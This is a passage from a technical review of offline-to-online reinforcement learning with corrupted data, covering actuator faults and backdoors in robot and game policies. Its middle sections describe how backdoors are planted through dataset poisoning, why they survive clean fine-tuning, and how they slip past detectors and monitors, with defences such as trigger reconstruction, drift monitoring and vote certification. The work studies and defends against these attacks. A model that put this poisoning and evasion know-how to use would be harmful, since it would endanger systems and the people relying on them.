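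False states must therefore harm the policy through training. When a stored record pairs a good torque with the wrong posture, the new policy learns to use that torque in the wrong posture, and the critic learns from a correct outcome attached to a situation that never occurred. The robot then acts on its true posture with a badly trained policy. He and colleagues also mention that false states distort the critic's updates, and that part of their explanation does fit the design.

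The scores with corrupted states leave out the harm from acting on false readings, so they may be too optimistic when a faulty sensor feeds both the controller and the log.

### Separating inherited corruption from new corruption

He and colleagues also varied the online corruption on Walker2d while keeping the offline corruption fixed. Of their experiments, this one comes closest to measuring which effects of offline corruption fine-tuning removes. Before fine-tuning, the policies pretrained with RIQL scored 80.0 when the offline data had corrupted next states and 85.9 when it had corrupted actions.

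| New data | Next states: PEX | Next states: RPEX | Actions: PEX | Actions: RPEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 94.8 | 98.9 | 101.8 | 102.5 |
| 50% corrupted, scale 1 | 89.5 | 92.2 | 109.2 | 118.9 |
| 30% corrupted, scale 2 | 37.6 | 77.8 | 69.5 | 97.0 |

With clean new data, both methods improved on the pretrained policy by 14.8 to 18.9 points, even though they kept replaying the corrupted log. Pretraining on a corrupted log therefore did not prevent useful fine-tuning on this task.

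The size of the errors mattered more than their number. Corrupting 30% of the records at scale 2 instead of 50% at scale 1 raises the average size of the errors over all records only from 0.25 to 0.30 standard deviations, but it makes the average squared error 2.4 times as large. PEX's score with corrupted next states fell from 89.5 to 37.6. RPEX's advantage was also greatest in the 30%, scale 2 setting. The standard deviation reported there for RPEX with corrupted actions, 105.3, is probably a misprint, because at least one run would have to score about twice as high as the expert.

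In the experiments with corrupted actions, both methods scored higher when half of the new actions were false than when all of them were correct. This puzzling result, which He and colleagues do not explain, is a reason not to treat the difference between two rows as a simple measure of the harm done by new corruption.

The table still cannot show how much damage fine-tuning inherits, because every policy in it started from a corrupted log. A full comparison would cross the two phases:

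| | Clean new data | Corrupted new data |
|---|---|---|
| Clean pretraining | Not tested | Not tested |
| Corrupted pretraining | Tested on Walker2d, two fields | Tested on all three tasks, four fields |

RPEX scored 98.9 after pretraining on false next states and fine-tuning on clean data. If clean pretraining would also have led to about 99, fine-tuning removed all the inherited damage. If it would have led to 115, about 16 points of damage remain. Both are possible, since RPEX reached 118.9 on the same task with corrupted actions.

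The other missing experiment, clean pretraining followed by corrupted fine-tuning, would show whether a good starting policy protects against false records in the new data. *Adversarial Fine-tuning in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control* (2025) combines clean pretraining with disturbed fine-tuning, but it aims to train a policy that withstands disturbed actions, which is a different problem from false records.

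Even the crossed design would not separate damage in the pretrained weights from damage renewed by replaying the old log during fine-tuning. Separating them would require running each combination with and without the old log. Another useful test would pretrain a policy and critic on a corrupted log, then replay a clean copy of the same log during fine-tuning. This is easy on a benchmark because the original records still exist.

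Later work has not filled these gaps. Xu and Chen (November 2025) and Houssaini and colleagues (June 2026) corrupted only offline data and did not fine-tune on corrupted experience. The scores for corruption in both phases therefore come from one research group and, apart from the AntMaze tests, from three locomotion tasks.

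## Planted triggers and whether clean fine-tuning removes them

The corruption in the experiments above lowers a policy's score in ordinary tests, so a designer can see that something is wrong. A backdoor barely changes that score until its trigger appears, and the attacker can wait until after deployment to present the trigger.

In *BAFFLE*, Gong, Yang and colleagues (2022) planted backdoors by altering offline datasets, without access to the simulator or the victim's training process. They then tested whether further training on clean data would remove the backdoors.

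### Planting a backdoor in a tenth of the data

Gong and colleagues trained an agent on the dataset to earn as little reward as possible, which gave them a harmful action for each recorded state. They then picked 10% of the records at random and, in each, added the trigger to the state, replaced the recorded action with the harmful one, and set the reward higher than 75% of the rewards in the dataset. On the simulated robots, the trigger sets three velocity readings to their median values, so none of them looks unusual by itself. In a driving task, the trigger is a small white square in the corner of the camera image.

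They trained nine algorithms on the altered data, including IQL, CQL and behavioural cloning. During testing the trigger appeared either once, for 20 steps in a row, or for a single step in every 20. These are the average losses in performance, on a scale that runs from the worst agent on each task to the best:

| Task | No trigger | Trigger for 20 steps in a row | Trigger every 20th step |
|---|---|---|---|
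| Hopper | 9.6% | 63.2% | 39.2% |
| HalfCheetah | 0.3% | 53.9% | 23.4% |
| Walker2d | 3.0% | 64.7% | 29.9% |
| Driving | 0.7% | 47.4% | 17.2% |

The first column compares the poisoned agents with agents trained on clean data, and its average is 3.4%. The other two compare the poisoned agents with their own performance when the trigger is absent. The trigger does little harm to agents trained on clean data. When it appeared every 20th step, they lost 3.3% on average, while the poisoned agents lost 27.4%.

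Results varied between algorithms. With the 20-step trigger, IQL lost 80.2% on Hopper but only 9.1% in the driving task. Behavioural cloning's return on Hopper fell from 3,544 to 699 because it copies the harmful actions. Averaging over similar records protects imitation from scattered errors, but here nearly all the records that contain the trigger also contain a harmful action. RIQL's Huber loss would probably fail for the same reason, since it relies on false records being a minority among similar steps.

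### Fine-tuning on clean records

Gong and colleagues fine-tuned each poisoned agent on the original versions of the records they had replaced, which the agent had never seen. They trained for 50,000 epochs, a tenth of the original training, and kept the other settings the same. They then showed the trigger every 20th step. Average performance with the trigger present changed by 3.4% on Hopper, 8.1% on HalfCheetah, −0.9% on Walker2d and 1.2% in the driving task.

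Even the largest of these gains is small compared with the damage. On HalfCheetah, the trigger had reduced performance by 23.4%, so an 8.1% gain on the remaining 76.6% recovers about a quarter of the loss. On Hopper, the gain recovers about a twentieth.

The likely reason is that clean data never contains the trigger. Suppose the walking robot's poisoned policy outputs a torque of 0.40 in some posture, which is correct, and −0.60 when the trigger is also present. A clean record of that posture also has a torque of 0.40, so the policy's error on it is zero and training has nothing to correct. The triggered response is wrong by 1.00, but training on clean records never measures that error. If the policy were a lookup table, the triggered entry would never change. A neural network uses shared weights for both responses, so clean training may shift the triggered one by accident, but the loss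 does not push it towards 0.40.

Ordinary noise is easier to correct than a planted trigger because its effects appear in states the policy visits. If a robot has learned from false records to apply a bad torque in a posture that occurs in every stride, it will use that torque online, stumble, and record the result.

Gong and colleagues used a fixed dataset, so their test does not establish what online fine-tuning would do. Online fine-tuning adds new records, but few or none will contain the trigger unless someone presents it. An attacker has good reason to withhold the trigger during this stage, because each failure it caused would add data the agent could use to unlearn the planted action.

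Replaying the old log during fine-tuning could also reinforce the backdoor. If half of each batch of 256 comes from a log with 10% poisoned records, each batch contains about 13 poisoned records on average, and these continue to train the agent to take the harmful action. Gong and colleagues left the poisoned records out of fine-tuning, so their result does not include this effect.

### Retraining through interaction

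Other researchers have tested longer training, including training in the environment. *BACKDOORL* (2021) describes an attack on agents in two-player games, triggered by a sequence of the opponent's moves. It reports that retraining the victim for 200 epochs on 1,000 normal episodes raised its winning rate in three of four games and lowered it by 4.9% in the fourth. Another 500 epochs changed the winning rate by less than 1%.

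*UNIDOOR* (2025) describes a test with far more training, which ran for another million steps on Acrobot and five million on Pendulum, both simple control tasks. The trigger's success rate fell gradually, but the backdoor survived. Varying the learning rate during retraining reduced the success rate less and badly damaged normal performance.

A more recent comparison is less discouraging. Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *BehaviorGuard*, retrained poisoned video-game policies in the environment with PPO, a standard online algorithm. They compared this with SHINE, a 2024 method that first reconstructs the trigger and then fine-tunes the policy to suppress it. These are the average scores:

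| Game | Trigger absent, before repair | Trigger present, before repair | Trigger present, after retraining | Trigger present, after SHINE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 445.3 | 33.1 | 309.0 | 570.9 |
| Space Invaders | 722.2 | 114.1 | 752.0 | 951.5 |
| Pong | 16.9 | 2.1 | 3.0 | 17.9 |

Retraining recovered about two thirds of the lost score in Breakout and all of it in Space Invaders. In Pong it recovered almost nothing, and it lowered the score without the trigger from 16.9 to 7.1.

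Yu and colleagues write that retraining failed in all three of their two-player games, but their results suggest a partial recovery. In one game, the win rate with the trigger present rose from 18.8% to 37.4% after retraining, compared with 49.9% without the trigger.

These results show that a backdoor can fade during online training, but they are hard to apply to a poisoned log. The attacker in this study controlled the victim's whole online training process, including its rewards. The main text also does not specify whether the trigger appeared during retraining. If it did, the policies could have learned directly from their mistakes; otherwise, the recovery came from accidental changes to shared weights.

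*TrojanTO* (2025) provides a counterexample among policies trained offline. It reports that fine-tuning on just 10 clean trajectories was an effective defence for sequence models similar to the Decision Transformer. The attack plants the backdoor by fine-tuning an already trained model. A backdoor added late may be easier to overwrite than one the policy learned throughout training, which could explain the difference from the results of Gong and colleagues. Persistence therefore seems to depend on the attack and the model, so a designer can't assume that clean fine-tuning will either work or fail.

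### Repair with the trigger present

A more direct repair is to show the policy the trigger together with the correct action. *TMT* (2026) does this for vision-language-action policies, which control a robot from camera images and written instructions. The method makes a frozen copy of the poisoned policy, π, and trains a second copy, $\pi_\psi$, to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\|\pi_\psi(o,u)-\pi(o,u)\|^2+\|\pi_\psi(\tilde o,u)-\pi(o,u)\|^2\right]$$

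Here *o* is a clean observation, $\tilde o$ is the matching observation with the trigger, and *u* is the instruction. The frozen copy chooses actions from the clean observation, and the method runs those actions in both a clean and a triggered version of the environment. In the torque example, the first term starts at zero, and the second, which is the error that clean fine-tuning never measures, starts at 1.00.

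This repair requires triggered observations, but a designer with a poisoned log usually doesn't know the trigger. *PolicyCleanse* (2022), which addresses two-player games, therefore searches for the trigger before repairing the policy. SHINE and an earlier method, BIRD, also reconstruct the trigger first. SHINE scored 17.9 on Pong, compared with 3.0 for plain retraining. This fits the view that the main obstacle is a lack of triggered observations, although the two methods differ in other ways.

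The search for the trigger can fail. Yu and colleagues tested an attack that limits its changes to the rewards, which makes the trigger harder to find from abnormal returns. BIRD restored 64% of the lost performance against this attack, down from 88% against ordinary attacks, and SHINE restored 72%, down from 107%.

*Plan2Cleanse* (Chen, Chin and colleagues, 2026) avoids retraining. It uses tree search in a simulator to look for sequences of opponent moves that make the policy fail. After deployment, when the opponent's moves match a sequence it has found, it plans a safe action over a short horizon. In a game between simulated humanoids, this raised the win rate from 35% to 53%. The backdoor remains in the weights, so any policy fine-tuned from them could inherit it.

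### Detecting poisoned records and triggered behaviour

Deleting the poisoned records before pretraining would make repair unnecessary. Gong and colleagues tried two methods of finding them. Activation clustering sorts a trained network's internal responses into two groups and flags a group if it is unusually small, while the spectral method flags a preset number of suspicious records. The researchers scored both methods by F1, which has a maximum of 1 and combines the share of flagged records that are poisoned with the share of poisoned records that are flagged.

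Across both methods and all nine algorithms, F1 averaged 0.12 on Hopper, 0.07 on HalfCheetah, 0.21 on Walker2d and 0.34 in the driving task. If a tenth of the records are poisoned, flagging every record would score 0.18, which is better than the averages for Hopper and HalfCheetah. But detection worked in some cases. With CQL, activation clustering found every poisoned record in the driving task with no false alarms, though it found none on HalfCheetah.

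A third method, Neural Cleanse, tries to recover the trigger from the trained agent. It identified none of the nine poisoned agents on Hopper or HalfCheetah, and one of nine on each of the other tasks.

Gong and colleagues also tested a defence that projects observations onto a set of directions considered safe before they reach the policy. On HalfCheetah, it raised the return of BEAR, one of the nine algorithms, with the trigger present from 3,090 to 4,021, close to its normal 4,100. But IQL's triggered return on Hopper stayed near 2,700, below its normal 3,570.

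Yu and colleagues instead monitor the policy's actions after deployment. At each step, their method computes a drift score,

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_k\left(\frac{p_k-\mu_k}{\sigma_k}\right)^2$$

where $p_k$ is the probability of action *k*, and $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$ are its mean and standard deviation in clean runs. If a policy with two actions usually gives them probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8, each with a standard deviation of 0.05, a shift to 0.4 and 0.6 scores 16. A shift of one standard deviation in each scores 1. After five high scores in a row, the method starts replacing about half of the policy's actions with the usual action for that time step. This raised the triggered Pong score from 2.1 to 18.2.

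Fine-tuning complicates this kind of monitoring because it changes the policy's normal behaviour. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that an updated policy may need a new baseline. Without one, an improvement learned online could look like a backdoor. But if the trigger is present when the new baseline is recorded, harmful actions could look normal.

### Certifying a decision by vote

Certification limits how much an attacker can change, and it doesn't require finding the poisoned data. Unlike the worst-case bounds discussed earlier, *COPA* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2022) gives a number that a designer can compute for a particular decision.

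The designer divides the dataset into partitions, using a fixed rule that assigns each trajectory according to its own contents. A separate policy learns from each partition, and the policies then vote on every action. Adding or removing one trajectory can change only one partition, and therefore only one vote. If the leading action has $n_1$ votes and its closest rival has $n_2$, the decision stays the same for up to

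$$K=\left\lfloor\frac{n_1-n_2}{2}\right\rfloor$$

additions or removals, with a small adjustment for ties. Replacing a trajectory counts as two changes, because the old one leaves a partition and the new one may enter another.

Suppose 11 policies vote on whether a car should brake, and the attacker turns votes for braking into votes for accelerating:

| Votes changed | Brake | Accelerate | Decision |
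|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 3 | Brake |
| 2 | 6 | 5 | Brake |
| 3 | 5 | 6 | Accelerate |

Here *K* is 2, so the decision is safe against two added or removed trajectories, or one replacement. The certificate guarantees only that the decision would not change, so if most of the policies are wrong for some other reason, it certifies a wrong decision.

A close vote offers little or no protection, so Wu and colleagues also count votes over several recent steps. In their example, six policies split evenly at the current step, and a single changed vote could reverse the decision. Over the last seven steps the count is 36 to 6, and changing any two of the policies would not reverse the decision. This helps when the same action is right for several steps in a row, as in the game Freeway, but less when the best action changes quickly.

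They also certify a minimum return, assuming a deterministic environment, by searching every trajectory that the permitted alterations could cause.

The method would not protect against an attack as large as the one by Gong and colleagues. With 50 policies, the number Wu and colleagues used in their main tests, even a unanimous vote tolerates at most 25 added or removed trajectories, or 12 replaced ones. The HalfCheetah dataset has 1,000 trajectories of 1,000 steps each. Altering a random 10% of the steps would affect practically every trajectory, and even if the changes were confined to 100 whole trajectories, they would exceed the limit. The method also requires a discrete set of actions, whereas the robots' torques are continuous.

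*Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses differential privacy to extend certification to general offline RL. Differential privacy adds noise during training to limit the influence of any one part of the data. The guarantees cover both individual actions and expected return.

Wu and colleagues' guarantee applies to the policies as they stand after offline training. Whether it still holds after fine-tuning depends on how the designer collects and shares the new data. If every policy trains separately on the same trusted, fixed dataset, an altered offline trajectory can still affect only the policies whose partitions it enters or leaves. The designer can then recount the votes and compute a new *K*. If fine-tuning moved the count in the braking example from 8–3 to 6–5, the guarantee would offer no protection.

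If the policies instead act together by voting and all learn from the resulting experience, the guarantee no longer holds. One altered offline trajectory could reverse a close vote, lead the car into different states, and so change the training data of every policy. To keep the policies separate, each would have to collect its own experience and learn only from that. With 50 policies, this would multiply the amount of online training needed. Covering an attacker who could also alter the new records would require a separate bound.

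## Fine-tuning under actuator faults, in simulation and on robots

A weak motor and a logging error can leave the same record in the replay buffer: a command paired with an outcome it would not have produced on a healthy robot. Whether training on that record helps depends on which robot will later run the policy.

In *Adversarial Fine-tuning in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control*, Ayabe, Kera and Kawamoto pretrained policies on clean data and then disturbed the robot's motors during fine-tuning. They worked only in simulation. Their faults scale each motor's torque:

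$$\tilde a = a + \delta \odot a$$

Here ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication, so if the knee's entry in δ is −0.3, the knee delivers 70% of the commanded torque. The entries of δ lie between −0.3 and 0.3 for Hopper and HalfCheetah, and between −0.5 and 0.5 for Ant, a four-legged robot. Each fault stays constant throughout an episode.

### Why pessimism blocks compensation

Policies trained offline cope badly with such faults. In *Robustness Evaluation of Offline Reinforcement Learning for Robot Control Against Action Perturbations*, Ayabe, Otomo and colleagues (2024) trained three offline methods on expert data for HalfCheetah. The resulting policies had an average return of 10,814 without faults, 7,756 with random faults and 595 with adversarial faults, which were chosen to do the most harm. Three online algorithms averaged 7,187 without faults and 4,180 with adversarial ones. Offline training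 on the more varied medium data gave 5,536 without faults and 3,281 with adversarial ones.

Suppose the walking robot's knee has to deliver a torque of 0.40 in some posture, and a fault reduces its output to 70% of the commanded torque. A command of 0.40 now delivers 0.28, so the robot has to command about 0.57. If the expert's torques in that posture all lie between 0.35 and 0.45, an offline method that stays close to the data will not choose 0.57. A more varied log might contain that command, but with the outcome from a healthy robot, where 0.57 is too strong.

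Ayabe, Kera and Kawamoto state this as a sufficient condition. Let $\pi_\beta$ be the policy that produced the data, and suppose the offline method enforces

$$D\big(\pi(\cdot|s),\pi_\beta(\cdot|s)\big)\le\epsilon$$

where *D* measures the difference between two policies. If good performance under the fault requires commands outside this limit in some states, they argue, the method can't generally be expected to learn them from the dataset. Their proof sketch makes two points: the clean dataset has no examples of what happens under the fault, and the constraint rules out the large change that compensation needs.

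The second point almost restates the assumption. The sketch doesn't show that compensating for a particular fault would exceed the limit, or calculate how much the constraint reduces performance. It also assumes a hard limit, whereas the paper's own pretraining method uses a penalty that a large enough difference in the critic's values can outweigh. The first point would hold without any pessimism, since nobody can tell from a clean log which motor will fail.

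### From clean pretraining to faulty practice

For pretraining they used TD3+BC, which trains the policy to maximise

$$Q(s,\pi(s))-\|\pi(s)-a\|^2$$

The squared term penalises departures from the recorded action. After five million updates on expert data, they dropped this penalty and fine-tuned for a million steps with TD3, the online algorithm that TD3+BC is based on. In a separate test, keeping the penalty slowed adaptation and slightly lowered the final scores.

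They also varied how much of the old dataset they put in the buffer at the start of fine-tuning. Old data helped on HalfCheetah and Ant, but using more than 10% of it made little further difference. On Hopper, less old data worked better, so they used none. The old records are accurate for a healthy robot, but they pair a command of 0.40 with an outcome that the faulty knee can't produce.

Before fine-tuning, they searched for harmful faults with differential evolution. The search keeps a population of candidate faults, each with one number per motor. To improve a candidate, it takes the most harmful fault found so far and adds a scaled difference between two other candidates. It then mixes the result with the original candidate, clips the numbers to the permitted range, and tests the new fault on the pretrained policy. If the policy's return is no higher than under the original candidate,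 the new fault replaces that candidate.

Searching in advance avoids a new search at every training step, but it still requires many test episodes. The 2024 study by Ayabe and colleagues used 30 generations of 45 candidates for Hopper, which requires at least 1,350 episodes. Ayabe, Kera and Kawamoto describe their method as sample-efficient, but they count only the interaction during fine-tuning. On a physical robot, the search would also mean looking for ways to make the robot fall.

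### Scores with and without faults

In the main comparison, the harmful faults were active with a fixed probability *q*, set to 0.5 for Hopper and 0.1 for the other two robots. The baselines were the pretrained policy, training from scratch with harmful faults, and fine-tuning with no faults or random ones. These are the average normalised scores over five runs:

| Task | Fault during the test | Offline only | From scratch, harmful faults | Fine-tuned, no faults | Fine-tuned, random faults | Fine-tuned, harmful faults |
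|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | None | 111.1 | 80.9 | 88.5 | 102.5 | 84.3 |
| | Random | 62.9 | 77.2 | 78.5 | 95.8 | 89.3 |
| | Harmful | 13.7 | 57.0 | 16.7 | 57.4 | 83.5 |
| HalfCheetah | None | 96.6 | 34.2 | 92.7 | 93.7 | 89.7 |
| | Random | 75.0 | 30.5 | 73.4 | 82.7 | 73.8 |
| | Harmful | 12.1 | 27.6 | 41.0 | 51.7 | 55.3 |
| Ant | None | 119.9 | 34.4 | 127.7 | 134.2 | 130.0 |
| | Random | 86.6 | 31.8 | 103.4 | 104.6 | 99.6 |
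| | Harmful | −21.0 | 24.0 | 32.9 | 56.2 | 91.6 |

Fine-tuning with harmful faults gave the best protection against them, although performance usually dipped at first, as it often does on clean data. Fine-tuning without any faults produced about two thirds of the improvement on HalfCheetah, about half on Ant, and almost none on Hopper. On all three tasks, fine-tuning with random faults protected against random faults better than fine-tuning with harmful ones did, and it reduced Hopper's normal performance less.

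The harmful test faults were new, but the search had chosen them because they harmed the pretrained policy. A fine-tuned policy may have different weaknesses, so these scores do not measure its worst case.

The protection also depends on how the fault varies over time. In another test, Ayabe, Kera and Kawamoto chose a new fault at every step, using the critic's gradient to find the most harmful one. The pretrained Ant policy scored 72.1 under these changing faults. Its score fell to 49.6 after three million steps of fine-tuning with constant faults, but rose to 97.1 after fine-tuning with changing faults.

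The approach also worked with IQL pretraining and SAC fine-tuning in place of TD3+BC. The score under harmful faults rose from 15.8 to 66.9 on Hopper, from 4.9 to 65.9 on HalfCheetah and from −24.0 to 113.9 on Ant. Normal performance on Hopper again fell, from 107.6 to 73.6.

### Changing the fault rate during training

A policy that sees only the current state may not be able to tell whether a motor is weak, so it has to compromise. Suppose a knee needs a torque of 0.40, and its motor delivers all of the commanded torque half the time and 70% of it otherwise. If the cost is the squared error in the delivered torque, the best single command is about 0.46, which delivers 0.46 when the motor is healthy and 0.32 when it is weak. Training with the fault more often pushes the command towards 0.57, which reduces the error when the motor is weak but increases it when the motor is healthy.

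Ayabe, Kera and Kawamoto therefore tried changing *q* during training. Their linear schedule raises it by a constant amount at each update. The adaptive schedule uses

$$q\leftarrow\mathrm{clip}\big(q+\eta(\bar R_n-\bar R_{n-1}),\,0,\,1\big)$$

Here $\bar R_n$ is a smoothed test score that gives 90% of the weight to the latest evaluation, and η sets the size of the change. With scores written as fractions and η = 1, the setting for Hopper, a rise from 0.60 to 0.69 increases *q* by 0.09. An equal fall would undo this. So unless *q* reaches 0 or 1, it depends only on the difference between the current score and the first one.

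According to a supporting lemma, a change in *q* is safe on average if the improvement from training exceeds the sensitivity of the return to *q* times the size of the change. The lemma assumes that training never lowers the expected return at a fixed *q*. The sensitivity is also unknown in practice, so the designer has to tune η.

They adjusted the linear schedule to give the same average fault rate as the adaptive one, then trained both for three million steps:

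| Task | Fault during the test | Linear, 1M steps | Linear, 3M steps | Adaptive, 1M steps | Adaptive, 3M steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | None | 95.1 | 76.5 | 100.2 | 97.5 |
| | Harmful | 30.7 | 79.1 | 87.9 | 81.5 |
| HalfCheetah | None | 91.7 | 88.7 | 89.0 | 93.0 |
| | Harmful | 58.7 | 76.4 | 63.4 | 75.1 |
| Ant | None | 125.0 | 123.7 | 124.8 | 130.8 |
| | Harmful | 84.6 | 117.7 | 98.2 | 118.5 |

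The paper attributes the linear schedule's loss of performance without faults to a buffer that fills with more and more data from the faulty robot. But the loss was large only on Hopper, at 18.6 points, compared with 3.0 on HalfCheetah and 1.3 on Ant. The adaptive schedule was also unstable on Hopper, where its score without faults dropped to 75.0 after two million steps before recovering to 97.5.

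### When the same record is a lesson or an error

According to the equations in *Adversarial Fine-tuning in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control*, the buffer stores the intended action with the reward and next state that the disturbed action produced. For the weak knee, it would hold records such as these:

| Stored command | Torque delivered (not stored) | Stored outcome |
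|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.28 | The knee sags |
| 0.57 | 0.40 | A good step |

To anyone who assumes a healthy knee, the first record looks like dynamics corruption. A logging fault could produce the same two records on a healthy robot if it always wrote down the outcome of 70% of the commanded torque. In both cases the policy learns to command 0.57, but the result depends on the robot that uses it:

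| Source of the records | Knee at deployment | Torque from a command of 0.57 |
|---|---|---|
| Weak knee | Still weak | 0.40, correct |
| Weak knee | Repaired | 0.57, too strong |
| Logging fault | Healthy all along | 0.57, too strong |

To tell these cases apart, any algorithm needs a measurement independent of the buffer, such as a torque sensor reading or a video of the robot.

Corruption-robust losses can therefore be the wrong choice when the fault is real. Suppose nine out of ten records of a step give the critic a target of 100.5, and the tenth, from a faulty episode, gives 41.1. Minimizing squared error gives an estimate of 94.6, while minimizing the Huber loss (with δ = 1) gives about 100.4. The Huber estimate is better if the tenth record is a logging error. But if the motor will fail in one episode out of ten after deployment, the correct average is 94.6, and the Huber estimate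 understates the effect of those failures.

Storing the delivered torque would make the record more accurate, but the policy would not learn to compensate for the weak knee. It would learn that a torque of 0.40 gives a good step, output 0.40, and get 0.28. It is somewhat unclear which action Ayabe, Kera and Kawamoto stored, because their algorithm listing overwrites the intended action with the disturbed one before the update. Their strong results under harmful faults are easier to explain if they stored the intended action, as in their equations.

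In one test, Ayabe and colleagues (2024) created false records by applying the disturbance to every action in the expert dataset while keeping the original rewards and next states. For the knee, this pairs a recorded torque of 0.28 with the good outcome that a torque of 0.40 produced, so the policy learns to use less torque when a weak motor would need more.

Training on harmful alterations of this kind lowered TD3+BC's return on a healthy Hopper from 3,597 to 353. The policy trained on clean data had scored 424 under a harmful fault, so a policy that copies the altered torques seems to reproduce the fault on a healthy robot. Random alterations left TD3+BC's return on Hopper almost unchanged, at 3,594, but cut IQL's on HalfCheetah from 9,316 to 3,618.

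### Learning on physical robots

Physical robots produce errors that simulated corruption tends to leave out, such as lost objects and unreliable detectors. The following robot studies can show whether a robot improves from poor starting data and how long that takes. They can't measure how much damage online learning removes, because none of them deliberately varied the rate or size of false records during pretraining or fine-tuning.

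Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Reinforcement Learning of Active Perception Behaviors*, trained a low-cost arm to pick up a small sweet without seeing it. The policy received only the sweet's starting position and the arm's joint positions. The training data came from about 100 attempts by a noisy script that succeeded about 20% of the time. After offline training, training continued on the arm for 1,200 transitions, or about 20 minutes.

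Both methods in the comparison use IQL's critic losses and weighted imitation. In advantage weighted regression (AWR), the critic gets the same limited inputs as the policy. In the proposed method, AAWR, the critic also gets the sweet's current position from a camera during training. During online practice, the share of trials in which the arm picked up the sweet rose from 71% to 89% with AAWR and fell from 62% to 55% with AWR. Each method had 40 test trials, so AWR's drop amounts to about three trials and could be chance. Still, with the same poor demonstrations and the same amount of practice, results were clearly better when the critic also received the sweet's position.

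Hu and colleagues also tested the effect of data quality, but only for policies trained offline. In a task where a robot searches a cluttered scene, they compared 195 demonstrations from four operators, 60% of them successful, with 50 from one expert, 94% of them successful. With the expert data, AAWR's search score rose from 54.8 to 73.2 and its rate of completed grasps rose from 20% to 50%, while the search score for behavioural cloning fell from 46.4 to 31.5. The two datasets differed in size and number of operators as well as quality.

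They also looked for false rewards caused by object-detection mistakes. They counted an episode as mislabelled if a high reward appeared in its first 30%, before the robot should have found the object. By this rule, 68.8% of the episodes for one bookshelf task were mislabelled, compared with 2.7% for a similar task. AAWR's search score was 81.3 on the first task and 92.4 on the second, and its completion rate was 44.4% on both. This suggests some tolerance of natural reward errors, but the tasks used different data, and the rule may have flagged episodes in which the robot had found the object early.

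Several studies start from large pretrained robot policies. *Stable and Efficient Real-World Online VLA Post-Training via Asynchronous Replay-Anchored Policy Improvement* (2026) describes RAPolicy, which fine-tunes a vision-language-action policy with some human intervention. The initial policies, trained on 10 demonstrations per task, succeeded in 5%, 15%, 0% and 10% of attempts on four tasks. Online learning raised these rates to 100%, 95%, 70% and 80%. On the first task, plugging in a charger, RAPolicy converged within 30 minutes.

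Human help also changes the quality of the data. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) describes HIL-SERL, a system that starts with 20 to 30 demonstrations and lets a person intervene during practice. The system adds these interventions to both the demonstration and online buffers, then samples equally from the two. Unlike a fixed corrupted log, the demonstration half of each batch can therefore improve during training.

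Failed attempts can be useful training data if the records are accurate. *Q-VGM* (2026) reports that a two-armed robot's policy succeeded in 12, 15 and 13 of 20 attempts on three tasks. After offline training on 100 of its own attempts per task, it succeeded in 19, 20 and 20. *Act2Goal* (2025) reports that online practice raised a robot's success rate at inserting a plug from 30% to 90%. In the paper's simulated tests, training on all attempts worked better than training only on successes or only on failures.

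*Act2Goal* uses hindsight experience replay, which relabels an attempt with the goal the robot reached, so a failed attempt becomes a correct example of reaching a different goal. The relabeling requires an accurate record of where the robot ended up.

*Solving Robotics Tasks with Prior Demonstration via Exploration-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) varies the quality of the demonstrated behaviour in a drawer-opening task, but does not falsify the records. When half of the data came from a random policy, TD3+BC learned a good policy, while behavioural cloning failed.

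The closest physical example of errors that affect both control and stored data is a humanoid robot that learns to dribble a football into a goal. Gao, Anilkumar and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Real-Robot Interaction without High-Quality State Estimates*, used only the robot's own sensors. When the ball left the camera's view, its estimated position could be wrong, and this error affected the robot's next action and possibly the recorded reward.

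They started each policy from scratch and mixed 50 expert demonstrations into online training, as RLPD does. Plain RLPD scored no goals in 7,000 training actions, and a version with a recurrent memory scored four. Their method scored nine, using a memory that predicts the ball's position and corrects the prediction only when the ball is in the camera's view. They also rewarded progress only while the robot was tracking the ball continuously.

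In a later test with five ball positions, their method scored from all five within four minutes each, the version with the simpler memory from four, and plain RLPD from none. The robot results come from single training runs, but both memory-based versions also did better than plain RLPD in simulation, with five runs per method. Gao and colleagues did not vary the demonstrations and leave the effect of demonstration quality to future work.

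Their buffer stores the command after software has smoothed it and applied safety limits. For example, if the policy outputs a forward speed of 1.0 while the robot is stationary, smoothing reduces the command to 0.65, which is the value the buffer records. A weak motor would affect the robot's motion only after that point, so the buffer would pair 0.65 with the faulty motor's outcome, and the critic could still learn from the fault.
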